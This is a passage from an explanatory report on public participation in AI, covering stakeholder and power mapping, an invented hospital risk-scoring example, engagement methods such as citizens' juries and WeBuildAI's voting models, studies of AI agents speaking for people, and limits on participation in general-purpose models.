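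Incentives better explain why organisations rarely share decisions. In Kallina's survey, 28 per cent of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. Similarly, 32 per cent said it affected people who were not users, but only 11 per cent had involved them. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve either group when they expected the system to affect it, although a survey of this size could have missed a modest difference. Federal targets and the threat of lawsuits also give agencies reasons to keep control, even though agencies have no sales to protect.

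Cost is the reason practitioners give most readily for not sharing decisions, but there is some evidence against it. *Participatory AI* (2025), which describes five Scandinavian projects, credits early participation with lowering later costs. Workshops with farmers spared an agricultural start-up expensive design changes, and partnerships with teachers prevented resistance to an education project. Nobody ran the same projects without participation for comparison, so the savings are the researchers' judgement.

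Even if the savings are real, they are a better argument for consultation than for sharing power. The start-up gained because the farmers told it something useful, which it could have learned without giving them a vote. Unless a union, works council or law requires an organisation to share decisions, it can use what people tell it and still decide alone. So I expect more training and larger budgets to produce more engagement, but not much more authority for the people engaged.

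The hardest explanation to test is that organisations deliberately use engagement to improve their reputation. One of Groves's interviewees worried about a "marketing veneer of responsible AI", and mocked the attitude that "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." But a company that engaged people mainly for show would presumably advertise it, and Groves's interviewees saw little reason to publish anything. Only 14 per cent of Kallina's respondents chose increasing public trust as a motive.

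Neither study can settle the question, because practitioners may not know why an executive approved a project, or may not want to say. The wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three reported using contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

Organisations can invite participation without sharing decisions even when everyone involved acts in good faith. A researcher can run an honest workshop, a manager can honestly decide that the launch cannot wait, and a press officer who attended neither meeting can then describe the product as co-designed. Pandey and Saxena also argue that the problem does not depend on anyone's motives, because official records filter out demands not to deploy a system.

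## How can differences in power be identified before anyone is invited?

Organisers can identify differences in power before they invite anyone by asking whose refusal would stop each decision about a system. At the US child welfare agency that shelved its risk-scoring tool, for example, a director's objection counted for more than a parent's would have. Most of the techniques for identifying these differences come from outside AI, and were developed by business managers, forestry advisers and protest campaigners, often for opposite purposes.

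### Listing the people a system affects

In *Who's in and why?*, a review of methods used in managing natural resources, Reed, Graves and colleagues (2009) divide stakeholder mapping into three steps: identifying stakeholders, sorting them into categories and investigating the relationships between them. They point out that many analysts skip the first step because they assume the stakeholders are obvious.

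In *Stakeholder power analysis*, a guide based on forestry and land-use projects, Mayers (2005) recommends using several methods to list stakeholders, because each method misses somebody. Experienced staff can name the groups they know, but those may not be representative. Public announcements attract people with good contacts, including local elites who put themselves forward. Organisers can also ask each stakeholder to name others, but the result depends on whom the first person knows. Mayers suggests asking who might lose from the plan, who already has rights, and who is likely to be voiceless.

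Even a careful list can leave people out. Mayers sorts an example hospital's stakeholders into internal groups such as nurses, external groups, and "interface" groups such as the board, which work across the hospital's boundary. The list includes patients among the external groups that provide "inputs", alongside equipment vendors, but omits the relatives who look after patients at home.

A chatbot can help draft a first list of stakeholders. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from biased AI, uses one to list active stakeholders, who shape a system, and passive ones, who only live with its results. Its list for a system at a bank includes the applicants' families and friends. But a chatbot cannot show whether the carers in a particular town have an organisation, or whether anyone at the hospital answers that organisation's letters.

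People who never use a system deserve particular attention. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that were not deliberately interacting with the system. In one, a magazine unknowingly received AI-generated submissions. Reported incidents are not a random sample of all harm, but the finding is a good reason not to start identifying stakeholders from a list of users.

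Some people also shape an AI system without meaning to. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, a study by Leah Ajmani and colleagues, defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. The team interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and grouped their experiences into three types: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner.

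The study adapts Arnstein's ladder into three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, which means being able to shape what comes of participating. Each rung requires the ones below it. A volunteer moderator whom the researchers call Sabrina knew that language models were learning from her platform, but she had not consented, because she could refuse only by leaving a community that mattered to her. "Fiona", a paid content moderator, had signed a contract without realising that her work was training an AI system, so her consent did not cover what she was actually doing.

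The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where frustrated people are easy to find. Their definition also doesn't fit people well if they are affected but contribute nothing, such as the child of someone refused a loan. Still, organisers can use the rungs to check whether each person on the list knows about the system, can refuse, and can change anything.

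### The grid of influence and interest

Once organisers have a list of groups, they usually place each one on a two-by-two grid. The Open University's *Power versus interest*, part of a course on IT systems, calls this the power/interest grid, or Mendelow's matrix. Reed and colleagues describe a common version that sorts people by their interest in a project and their influence over it. "Key players" have a lot of both, and organisers should actively cultivate them. "Context setters" have influence but little interest, and organisers should watch them in case they cause trouble. "Subjects" have a strong interest but little influence. The "crowd" has little of either and needs hardly any attention.

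The grid is quick to fill in and at least makes people discuss power openly. However, the Tamarack Institute's *It's Time to Do Stakeholder Mapping Differently* points out that the grid's purpose is to decide how much effort each group gets. Influence means the ability to help or harm the organisation's plans, so most of the effort goes to people the organisation needs or fears. Those with the most at stake and the least influence are considered if there is time.

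According to Reed and colleagues, business managers mainly used stakeholder analysis to identify people who could affect the firm and then mobilise, neutralise or defeat them. Mayers describes a program called Outrage, at about $3,000 a licence, in which companies rated their critics by "power" and "passion". It advised companies to give in to critics who had both and distract those who had power but no passion, while those with passion but no power were to be "defeated".

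The word "interest" is also a problem because it can mean either how much people have at stake or how much attention they are paying. A woman who cares for her mother at home may have a great deal at stake in a hospital's new software but never have heard of it, so an organiser who measures attention will put her in the crowd.

The same kind of grid can also lead to the opposite advice. Mayers plots power against "potential", which includes people's knowledge, their rights and how strongly a policy could affect them. Mayers advises involving people with high potential and little power, building their capacity and securing their interests. But Mayers also calls the approach "very utilitarian", and the grid still puts people low on both scales in a box marked "monitor or ignore".

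Other methods correct the grid more directly. Carol Colfer, whose 1995 work on forests Mayers cites, proposed giving local groups extra weight if they lacked power. A "rainbow diagram" separates how far people can affect a decision from how far it affects them. In "radical transactiveness", organisers begin with marginalised people, such as those who are poor, remote or isolated, which takes longer and costs more. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, draws on older work that ranks stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency. Ranking them this way at least distinguishes a group's power to make an organisation listen from the legitimacy of its claim to be heard.

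### Power mapping by campaigners

Community organisers draw similar charts from the side of the people affected. The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists, publishes a guide to power mapping, a method campaigners have used widely since the 1980s. Its example is a village in Mali where a Canadian mining company is polluting the land. The villagers first list everyone who caused the problem, could fix it or lives near it, including themselves. They then look for named individuals, because people inside institutions make the decisions.

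Next, they chart each person by how much power that person has over the issue and how much he or she supports the villagers. They use the chart to choose a primary target, someone who could grant what they want. If they cannot reach that person, they draw a second map of the people who can, known as secondary targets. The villagers may find that they have no influence over the company's chief executive in Canada but could press the Malian government to pass a law or insist on a clean-up.

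According to the Commons Library's workshop guide *Power Mapping*, a simple power map takes an hour or two to make with cards and a large sheet of paper. Keeping it accurate takes longer, because people change jobs and a map made in one place may be wrong in another. In *Power Mapping 101*, the NEA, a US teachers' union, also has members research a decision-maker's personal and professional connections.

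Campaigners have also applied the idea to algorithms. In *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, Takahashi describes a framework for tracing a system's effects on people and the ideas and interests behind it, using the predictive policing program PredPol as a case study. Other groups have used the framework to map their campaigns against the data company Palantir.

Mapping who can influence whom can reveal power that a single influence score would miss. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a Dutch municipality's register of its algorithms, involved municipal staff, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. The ombudsman has formal authority because the municipality must cooperate with an investigation. Civil society organisations have no formal authority and might look negligible on an influence grid, but they can publish research that persuades the ombudsman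 or a policymaker to act. The UK government's *Understanding stakeholders and political networks* recommends mapping such relationships after making a first list of stakeholders, partly because this often identifies people the list left out.

An organisation planning engagement can borrow the campaigners' approach by asking how somebody outside could stop the project. If nobody outside could, the organisation knows before inviting anyone that outside participants will have no power to stop it.

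### Questions to ask about the process

Power also depends on how organisers set up the engagement. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and shorter version of the review of 80 projects, drew five questions from older traditions of participation. The later review applied four of them to each project: why people should take part, what is on the table, whom to invite and what form participation should take. The fifth question, which applies to all the others, is how power is distributed among the participants and between them and the designers.

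A hospital team could ask 500 patients to rank what matters to them in home care and combine the rankings mathematically. Everyone's ranking would count equally, but the team would have chosen the options and would turn the result into a working model. If patients met to discuss the options, they could change their minds or propose other options, although the hospital could still ignore them.

The 2021 paper drew on 56 publications and 12 interviews to examine who answers these questions in practice. Laws, budgets and senior managers largely determined what was open to discussion and who was involved. Several public-sector interviewees described laws that required risk assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss only how to use them. The people running a project usually chose who counted as a stakeholder, what each person would do and whether the group had to reach agreement.

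Project leaders should therefore not be the only people who ask the five questions. In the fuller 2023 version, Delgado and colleagues suggest that participants, other affected people and policymakers can ask them too. A patients' group that receives an invitation could ask what is on the table before accepting.

In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) found that most of the AI projects they placed on Arnstein's ladder informed or consulted people. They also found that many papers were written in a way that made it hard to tell how much power participants had. A phrase such as "stakeholder-informed design" could mean that patients chose the goal or that somebody read their comments. Asking which rung an invitation offers is useful to both sides, but the answer should name the person who makes each decision.

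### An invented example: who gets a home visit

Suppose a hospital group has more patients at home than its nurses can visit. Its executives plan to buy a tool that predicts each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next 30 days, so that nurses can visit the patients with the highest scores first. Any such project has to make the same decisions.

The grid below shows the role each of five groups has in six decisions. A group that "decides" makes the final choice, one that "can block" can stop a choice it rejects, and one that "advises" can only give its view. A group marked "told" receives information, and a group marked "no role" receives none.

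| Decision | Executives | Vendor engineers | Nurses | Patients | Unpaid carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the tool | Decides | Advises | Told | No role | No role |
| Its goal | Decides | Advises | Advises | No role | No role |
| The data it uses | Decides | Can block | Told | Told | No role |
| The test of success | Decides | Advises | No role | No role | No role |
| Deployment | Decides | Can block | Advises | Told | No role |
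| Stopping it | Decides | Advises | Told | No role | No role |

At the start, executives decide everything. The engineers can refuse data their software cannot process and hold back a version that fails their technical checks. Nurses comment on the goal at one meeting and give feedback during a pilot, but cannot stop anything. Patients get a privacy notice and, later, a letter about the new system. Nobody has contacted the carers.

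Suppose a patient with dementia rarely needs an ambulance because her daughter washes her, manages her medicines and sits up with her at night. The tool gives the patient a low score and the nurses visit less often, so the daughter cuts her working hours to provide the missing care. Emergency admissions stay low, and the executives, who chose admissions as the test of success, conclude that the tool works.

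The daughter has no contract with anyone involved, but her work affects the score through her mother's records. This makes her a secondary stakeholder in Ajmani's sense. She is not even on the first rung, because she does not know the tool exists. On the usual grid she would be a "subject" at best. The grid of decisions is more useful here because it shows which decisions she has no power over. Better information about deployment would not help her much if she still had no say in how success is judged.

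The hospital should fill in the grid based on what has happened before. If nurses objected to the last piece of software and it went ahead unchanged, the hospital should record them as advisers, whatever role the project plan gives them. It could also ask some nurses, patients and carers to fill in their own copies, then compare the results. Mayers argues that an analysis is unlikely to be realistic unless stakeholders take part in it, but recommends starting with a few people and adding more over time.

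### What the grid misses

Two patients in the same cell can have very different amounts of power if one can switch to another home-care service and the other lives where there is only one. Mayers's checklist includes the question "Who is dependent on whom?", and an activist whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed proposed looking for places where people give up power because they have no alternative. The hospital could note beside each group what its members would lose if they left.

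The grid also doesn't show who is afraid to speak. A nurse on a temporary contract may not want to criticise a tool that the chief executive has praised, and a patient may worry that complaining will mean fewer visits. Writing these fears down can do harm, because, as Mayers warns, information about weaker groups can help powerful ones act against them. If the notes show that only the night nurses oppose the tool, a manager could punish them by changing their shifts. It is safer to record the fear without identifying who expressed it, and to let people see the notes before anyone circulates them.

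Differences within a group are also hard to see, which Mayers lists among the method's known weaknesses. The tool that takes visits away from the mother with dementia may give more to a patient who lives alone and is often in hospital, so one patient representative cannot easily speak for both. Mayers suggests checking whether a group chose its representative and whether that person regularly consults its members.

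Attending is also harder for some people than for others. A workshop on a Tuesday afternoon is part of an executive's job, but the daughter would lose pay and have to find someone to sit with her mother. Bondre observes that recruiting whoever is easiest to reach favours educated people who are comfortable with technology. The Alan Turing Institute's *Engage Inclusively* lists isolation and lack of internet access as further barriers, and asks teams to document their reasons when they settle for less engagement than they think a project needs. A column for the hours, travel and replacement care needed to attend would show the hospital what it is asking of each group.

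### Does mapping power change what happens?

There is little evidence that mapping power beforehand makes engagement more effective. When Reed and colleagues reviewed the methods in 2009, they found little information on how, when and why they work. Mayers calls power analysis highly effective for understanding who wins and loses from a policy, but adds that it cannot guarantee marginalised groups stronger representation. The campaigners' guides rely on organisers' experience, and successful campaigns are more likely than failed ones to become teaching examples. Data & Society (2023) points to evidence from several fields that participation can improve or stop projects, but this evidence does not show that mapping power beforehand was the reason.

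A map can help if organisers have overlooked somebody, but it will probably change less where managers know whom they are leaving out and have reasons for doing so.

Mapping may be more useful to the people left out. Mayers suggests that those who are losing can use it to learn what information and organisation they need to do better next time. In the invented example, suppose a carers' association discovers that a regional health authority funds the home visits and could suspend the money. The association would then have someone other than the executives to approach and would not have to wait for an invitation.

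## What methods exist for engaging people outside the organisation?

The hospital in the invented example could put its plan online and ask for comments, invite carers to a workshop, or give the carers' association seats on a board that can stop the tool. All three are forms of engagement, but only the board gives carers a part in the decision. The main methods range, very roughly, from open comment and surveys, which give participants the least authority, to standing boards, which give them the most.

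The order is rough because the same method can give participants more or less power. Groves and colleagues placed the methods their interviewees mentioned on Arnstein's ladder, with citizens' juries and audits under citizen power, and co-design and workshops under tokenism. This can overstate the power of juries, since a sponsor can ignore the verdict, and understate that of co-design, which sometimes determines how a product works. Asking who makes the decisions after the session is a safer way to judge how much power participants have.

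### Open comment and surveys

Open comment requires few resources from the organiser. An agency or company publishes a proposal, anyone may reply in writing, and staff read the replies. In the United States, federal agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version, but they still make the decision.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded attachments shorter than two pages, which earlier research had found unlikely to contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals. Individuals therefore sent at least 60% of all comments, but most of theirs were too short to be analysed. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments left after further screening, more than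 any other group.

The researchers chose to screen the comments, so the screening does not show that agencies ignored the short ones. But Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and a single paragraph seldom has room for either. They also cite evidence that mass campaigns, in which many people send the same text, have little measurable influence on final rules.

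Compared with business comments of the same length, university comments cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society comments 2.3 times as many, and individuals' comments 38 per cent fewer. More evidence doesn't necessarily bring more influence. Early studies of US rule-making found little sign that businesses had an unfair advantage, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence. Agencies also cite comments without changing a rule's binding text. This was true of about two-thirds of the citations in an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023.

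A survey can reach people who would never write to a government agency, and a good sample can represent a whole population. AI companies use surveys to ask how their models should behave. But whoever writes the questions controls the agenda, and respondents can rarely ask what happened to their answers. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places optional surveys and feedback forms on the lowest of four tiers of participation, where people are mainly consumers of a service.

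### Interviews and workshops

In an interview or workshop, people can raise things that nobody thought to ask about. A workshop usually takes a few hours. A researcher then turns the notes into a summary, which participants may never see, and the project team decides what to do with it.

Diverse Voices, a method from the University of Washington, is a structured way to get feedback on draft technology policy documents. Organisers recruit small panels from groups that the writers have probably overlooked, such as people with disabilities or people who have been in prison. Each panel discusses the draft, and the writers then decide what to change before finalising it. Because each panel meets only briefly, a project can run several. However, panel members are responding to a text someone else wrote and cannot insist on changes.

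Workshops often fail at recruitment. In 47 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, project leads chose participants based on what they presumed about a person's or group's background. One researcher they interviewed had started with people the team could easily contact, and regretted leaving out the groups the project was most meant to benefit.

### Co-design

Co-design ideally runs from the start of a project to its end. It shares many techniques with participatory design but, as Delgado and colleagues note, typically lacks the political aim and focuses on a specific product. One team designing a social robot interviewed participants, brainstormed with them, and later checked the final ideas with the community. Co-design usually produces a prototype, and the organisation decides whether to build it.

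Co-design takes weeks or months to do properly, but most of the projects in Delgado's review met their participants only once. Some practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed had seen co-design more often in research teams, which could set their own pace, than in product teams with strict deadlines.

Co-design goes wrong when designers ask people to choose among finished options. Critics call this "pseudo-participation" because the participants had no part in defining the problem.

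### Community-based system dynamics

System dynamics is a way of modelling a problem as a web of causes, including loops in which an effect influences its own cause. In community-based system dynamics, people who live with the problem help map these causes before developers decide what a model should predict.

In the hospital example, executives who measure only admissions would miss a feedback loop that a carer could draw in five minutes. When the daughter gives more care, her mother's risk score falls and nurses visit less often, so the daughter has to do even more.

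The method therefore gives people influence at an earlier and more important stage than most co-design does. But it needs a trained facilitator and several sessions, and Groves and colleagues complain that its proponents give only cursory detail on how to run it. Developers still decide which parts of the diagram go into the model, and they may drop a cause only because they have no data on it.

### Citizens' juries and assemblies

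A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears evidence, questions experts and writes recommendations. Organisers pick members at random, usually with adjustments so that the panel resembles the population. A citizens' assembly does the same with more people. Both take several days, and organisers often pay members for their time.

Participants spend much of that time learning. Supporters of deliberation object to polls because people's views change as they hear new information and other people's reasons. Companies have occasionally tried the method. Groves and colleagues mention a jury that Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts ran on algorithmic decision-making, and assemblies that Meta held with the Behavioural Insights Team on climate misinformation.

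The sponsor of a citizens' jury normally writes the question and receives the recommendations, so the jury can do excellent work on a question that hardly matters. Random selection is also likely to miss the people a system affects if there are few of them. If 500 of a town's 100,000 residents care for a relative with dementia, a random jury of 25 has roughly a seven in eight chance of including none of them. An organiser can reserve seats for carers, but then the jury no longer represents the town as a whole.

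### Audits and testing by affected people

Audits and tests examine a system that already exists. Members of a "red team" try to make a model produce outputs it shouldn't, and a bug bounty pays people who report flaws. These exercises can take from an afternoon to several months and produce a list of faults. If the company runs the test, it chooses what the testers see and which faults to fix.

Affected people have more power when they can run assessments without permission. Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, review the people who hire them. Workers who read a bad review can turn down the job. This gives them a modest form of independent power, although those who badly need the money may take the job anyway.

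An audit of a live system usually comes too late to protect the first people it harms. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue that governance of new technologies is often top-down and reactive, leaving marginalised communities little power to address harms until after they occur. Drawing on Detroit's food sovereignty movement, Katzman and colleagues used speculative workshops to anticipate how technology might affect a community's control over its food.

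### Standing boards

Unlike a one-off jury, a standing board can raise a subject again if an organisation ignores its first advice. Groves and colleagues describe a five-level scale of participation in data governance, with citizen-led boards at the top. Mushkani and colleagues call for local AI councils.

A board's power depends on which decisions must come before it, whether it can refuse them, who appoints its members, and how many seats each group has. Oakland and Amsterdam have bodies that advise on systems their governments want to use, but advice alone does not stop a purchase. New Haven's Hill neighbourhood had eleven of twenty-one seats and could win a vote, whereas two carers on a hospital board of twelve could not.

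Boards are expensive because their work is ongoing and members need pay, training and technical advice from outside the organisation. A board can fail when members grow too close to the managers they oversee, or when the organisation cuts the board's budget. Some communities instead get lasting control by owning their data and licensing it on their own terms.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote

All of these methods require people to turn up. WeBuildAI was an attempt to give people a vote on every decision an algorithm makes, without asking them each time.

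412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh that delivers surplus food to charities. When a shop has food it cannot sell, it calls the organisation, a dispatcher chooses a charity, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever charity was convenient, so a fifth of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer areas can mean longer drives, and staff were unsure how to balance fairness against driving distance.

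In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to set the balance. The 23 participants were three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donors. All except the staff had answered an email to 412 Food Rescue's contact list. All but one person was white. The researchers offered $10 an hour for four or five sessions over a year, and 15 participants finished.

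Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions on a screen. Each question described two possible recipients by features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and asked which should get the food. From the answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. The model for participant *i* then scored any recipient *x* as

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … ,

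where each *x* is a feature of the recipient and each β is that participant's weight for it. Somebody who cares about poverty gets a large positive weight on the poverty rate, and somebody who wants short drives gets a negative weight on travel time.

In another session, participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each feature. They later saw graphs of this rule and of the model that the program had learned for them, without being told which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

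The method affected what people seemed to believe. One staff member prioritised poorer areas when writing a rule, but shorter travel times when choosing between particular recipients, because those questions brought daily operations to mind. She kept the model that favoured short drives. The director of a shelter chose the rule he had written himself over a learned model, although the rule matched 76 per cent of his later choices and the model matched 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles.

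The learned models also varied in accuracy. For the 14 participants with complete results, they predicted 83 per cent of new choices on average, with a range of 56 to 94 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had reported an accuracy of roughly 90 per cent.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible charities. The program combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives *m* − *k* points to the option ranked *k*th out of *m*. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, the shelter 2 + 0 = 2 and the school 0 + 1 = 1, so the pantry wins.

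All but one participant thought a group's voting weight should depend on its role, and on average they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Only three staff members shared the 46 per cent, so each had about five times the weight of a participant from a recipient organisation. Participants wanted staff to have more weight because staff knew the whole operation, but this left 412 Food Rescue with nearly half the votes on its own algorithm. Eight of the 23 models represented people who had dropped out before the session for comparing models, so these models were still used in the vote without a final check by those people.

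Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its first choices with what dispatchers had done, so the algorithm did not change who received food during the study.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of charities that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between charities (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
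| Median poverty rate in the charity's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, the algorithm sent food to more charities and to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, so the drives might not be shorter in practice. More importantly, the researchers compared the algorithm with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm that staff had designed alone. Any program that tracks which charities have gone without would probably spread food more evenly than a busy dispatcher, so the results are not evidence that participation improved the algorithm. When the paper was published, the team was still planning a field trial.

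The interviews are better evidence of what participation added. Participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer. One staff member learned that volunteers cared less about short drives than she had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

Participants decided how much each feature and each group should count, but not whether 412 Food Rescue should use an algorithm at all. The researchers chose the final list of features from those that stakeholders had mentioned, and also chose the Borda count. They asked participants what they thought of it, but three found it hard to think of an alternative. A dispatcher would see the twelve highest-ranked charities and make the final choice, which almost everyone welcomed because a dispatcher has information the program lacks.

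The people who eat the food did not take part, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these recipients knew too little about how the service worked. Staff from the charities represented them, although the researchers planned to include recipients later.

### What happens to a minority

WeBuildAI's participants mostly agreed with one another, which made the choice of voting rule less important. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when people disagree. The simplest way to combine several models is to average their weights. Suppose 60 per cent of people want food to go to the largest charities, 40 per cent want it to go to the smallest, and their weights are exact opposites. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights, which produces the majority's ranking, so the minority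 loses every comparison for as long as the rule is in use.

Baharav and colleagues prove that a different average, based on the angles between people's sets of weights, avoids this under certain assumptions about the options. Over time, a group with 40 per cent of the voters would agree with at least 40 per cent of the pairwise rankings. On three real datasets, including one from WeBuildAI, people's preferences were so similar that every rule they tested was proportional enough. The rules differed in how proportional they were only when the researchers selected samples with more disagreement, so whoever picks the rule for a divided community also decides how often the minority wins.

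*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a co-designed method for dividing a budget, in which people review 30 project proposals before a workshop and then decide together how to balance individual votes against shared values. Each participant later gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their virtual share. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) only proposes extending the idea of voting models to AI systems built from many people's contributions, since the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves.

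### AI agents that speak for people

A model of somebody's preferences always produces an answer, whereas a charity worker who represents hungry families can say that she does not know what they want. AI agents, which use language models to argue on a person's behalf, also generate reasons for their answers.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested such agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited 746 people in the United States to divide an imaginary budget between four priorities. On deepfakes, for example, the priorities were better detection, public education, penalties and removal on request.

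Each person tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a text discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them briefly and then took their place in the discussion. An AI "Policy Writer" drafted the budget in both of these. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants preferred to speak for themselves, rating their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. They rated the agent process almost as fair as direct discussion, and the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. By the same calculation, agents closed about 58 per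 cent of the gap when people compared all three processes at the end, and 40 per cent in ratings given along the way.

In their written comments, participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and some were pleased with how well it made their case. But not everyone felt they had influence. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their views, were more inclined to prefer an agent to speaking for themselves.

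The team measured influence using simulated people. In one set of 6,000 discussions, each among five agents, the final budget overlapped by 75 per cent with what a simulated person wanted if that person had an agent in the group and by 69 per cent if they did not, a difference of about six percentage points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent at all. Agents also gained influence by cooperating less and by speaking later. In a separate experiment with models from several companies, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence. Someone who knew about these effects could get more than a fair share of influence. Eighty per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

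The best argument for agents is that they are cheap and can take part in many discussions at once, when the realistic alternative for many AI policies is no public discussion at all. After a short interview with a person, an agent could speak for her in dozens of discussions she has no time to attend, including technical ones for which she would otherwise need training. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss information that companies and governments cannot readily share with the public.

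However, replacing people with agents leaves the organiser with nobody who can object or refuse. The study's instructions did not allow agents to accept or reject proposals for the people they represented. A carer at a workshop can say that the hospital is asking the wrong question, walk out, or organise a campaign with the other carers afterwards, whereas her agent will keep discussing whatever the hospital gives it. Confidentiality is an especially weak argument for using agents, because a person who is not allowed to see the discussion cannot check what her agent conceded.

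The study also does not compare agents with people deliberating together, since no discussion included more than one human. Participants split evenly on which they would prefer. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. On the evidence so far, agents are a richer kind of survey. An organisation that uses them still has to give someone outside it the power to reject a decision if it wants to share that decision.

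### Choosing a method

The table lists the methods in order of the authority they usually carry, from least to most. An organiser can grant more, for example by promising in advance to follow a jury's verdict.

| Method | Usual authority | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Input only | Minutes per person | Widening input on subjects few people have time for |
| Surveys | Answers to set questions | Low | Measuring how common a view is |
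| Open comment | Advice from whoever writes in | Low | Gathering evidence and objections |
| Interviews and workshops | Advice | Hours per person | Finding problems nobody asked about |
| Co-design | Influence over a product's design | Weeks or months | Fitting a tool to people who want it |
| Community-based system dynamics | Influence over how developers define the problem | Several sessions and a trained facilitator | Tangled problems, before anyone chooses a model |
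| Citizens' juries | Well-informed advice | Several days, often paid | Questions of value that concern the whole public |
| Audits and testing | Evidence, which independent auditors can publish | Days to months | Finding faults in an existing system |
| Models that vote | A weighted vote within fixed rules | Several sessions per person | Frequent, similar decisions about sharing something out |
| Standing boards | Anything from advice to a veto | Permanent budget and staff | Systems that keep changing or could do serious harm |

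## How much say does the public have over general-purpose AI models?

A carer can tell a hospital why a tool for planning home visits would fail her mother, because she and the hospital both know what the tool is for. Commenting on a general-purpose model is much harder, because it is built for many uses, most of them unknown when its makers train it. Nobody can list the people it will affect or the decisions it will influence. AI companies have still tried to give the public some say, usually by asking about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. These participants have changed a few sentences in the companies' rules, but the companies decided which of the participants' wishes to act on in their products.

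### Why more uses leave less to decide

In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Harini Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected people can shape a model intended for almost any use. Corporate control is part of the cause. A few firms hold the data and computing power, answer to shareholders, and have often stressed that they are not liable for what customers do with their products. Participation also faces the ordinary obstacles inside companies, such as short deadlines and bringing people in late.

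The ceiling on participation would remain even if a charity or a government owned the model, because people know most about their own surroundings, while a general-purpose model needs rules that work everywhere. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could say far more about an AI tutor planned for her own classroom.

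They therefore propose adding places to participate that are closer to where people use the model. They describe three layers, named after parts of a floor. The foundation is the general-purpose model. The subfloor consists of shared data, audits, rules and adapted models for one field, such as medicine. Non-profits, local governments or unions could own it. The surface is a particular tool used in a particular place.

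One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. At the foundation, a patient can offer little more than a general wish that the model work for everybody. At the subfloor, patients' organisations could pool recordings of accents and dialects that the software mishears, use them to train a shared model, and decide which harms auditors should look for. At the surface, the patients and staff of one clinic could decide whether to use the software at all and how a patient can opt out, without having to repeat the audits.

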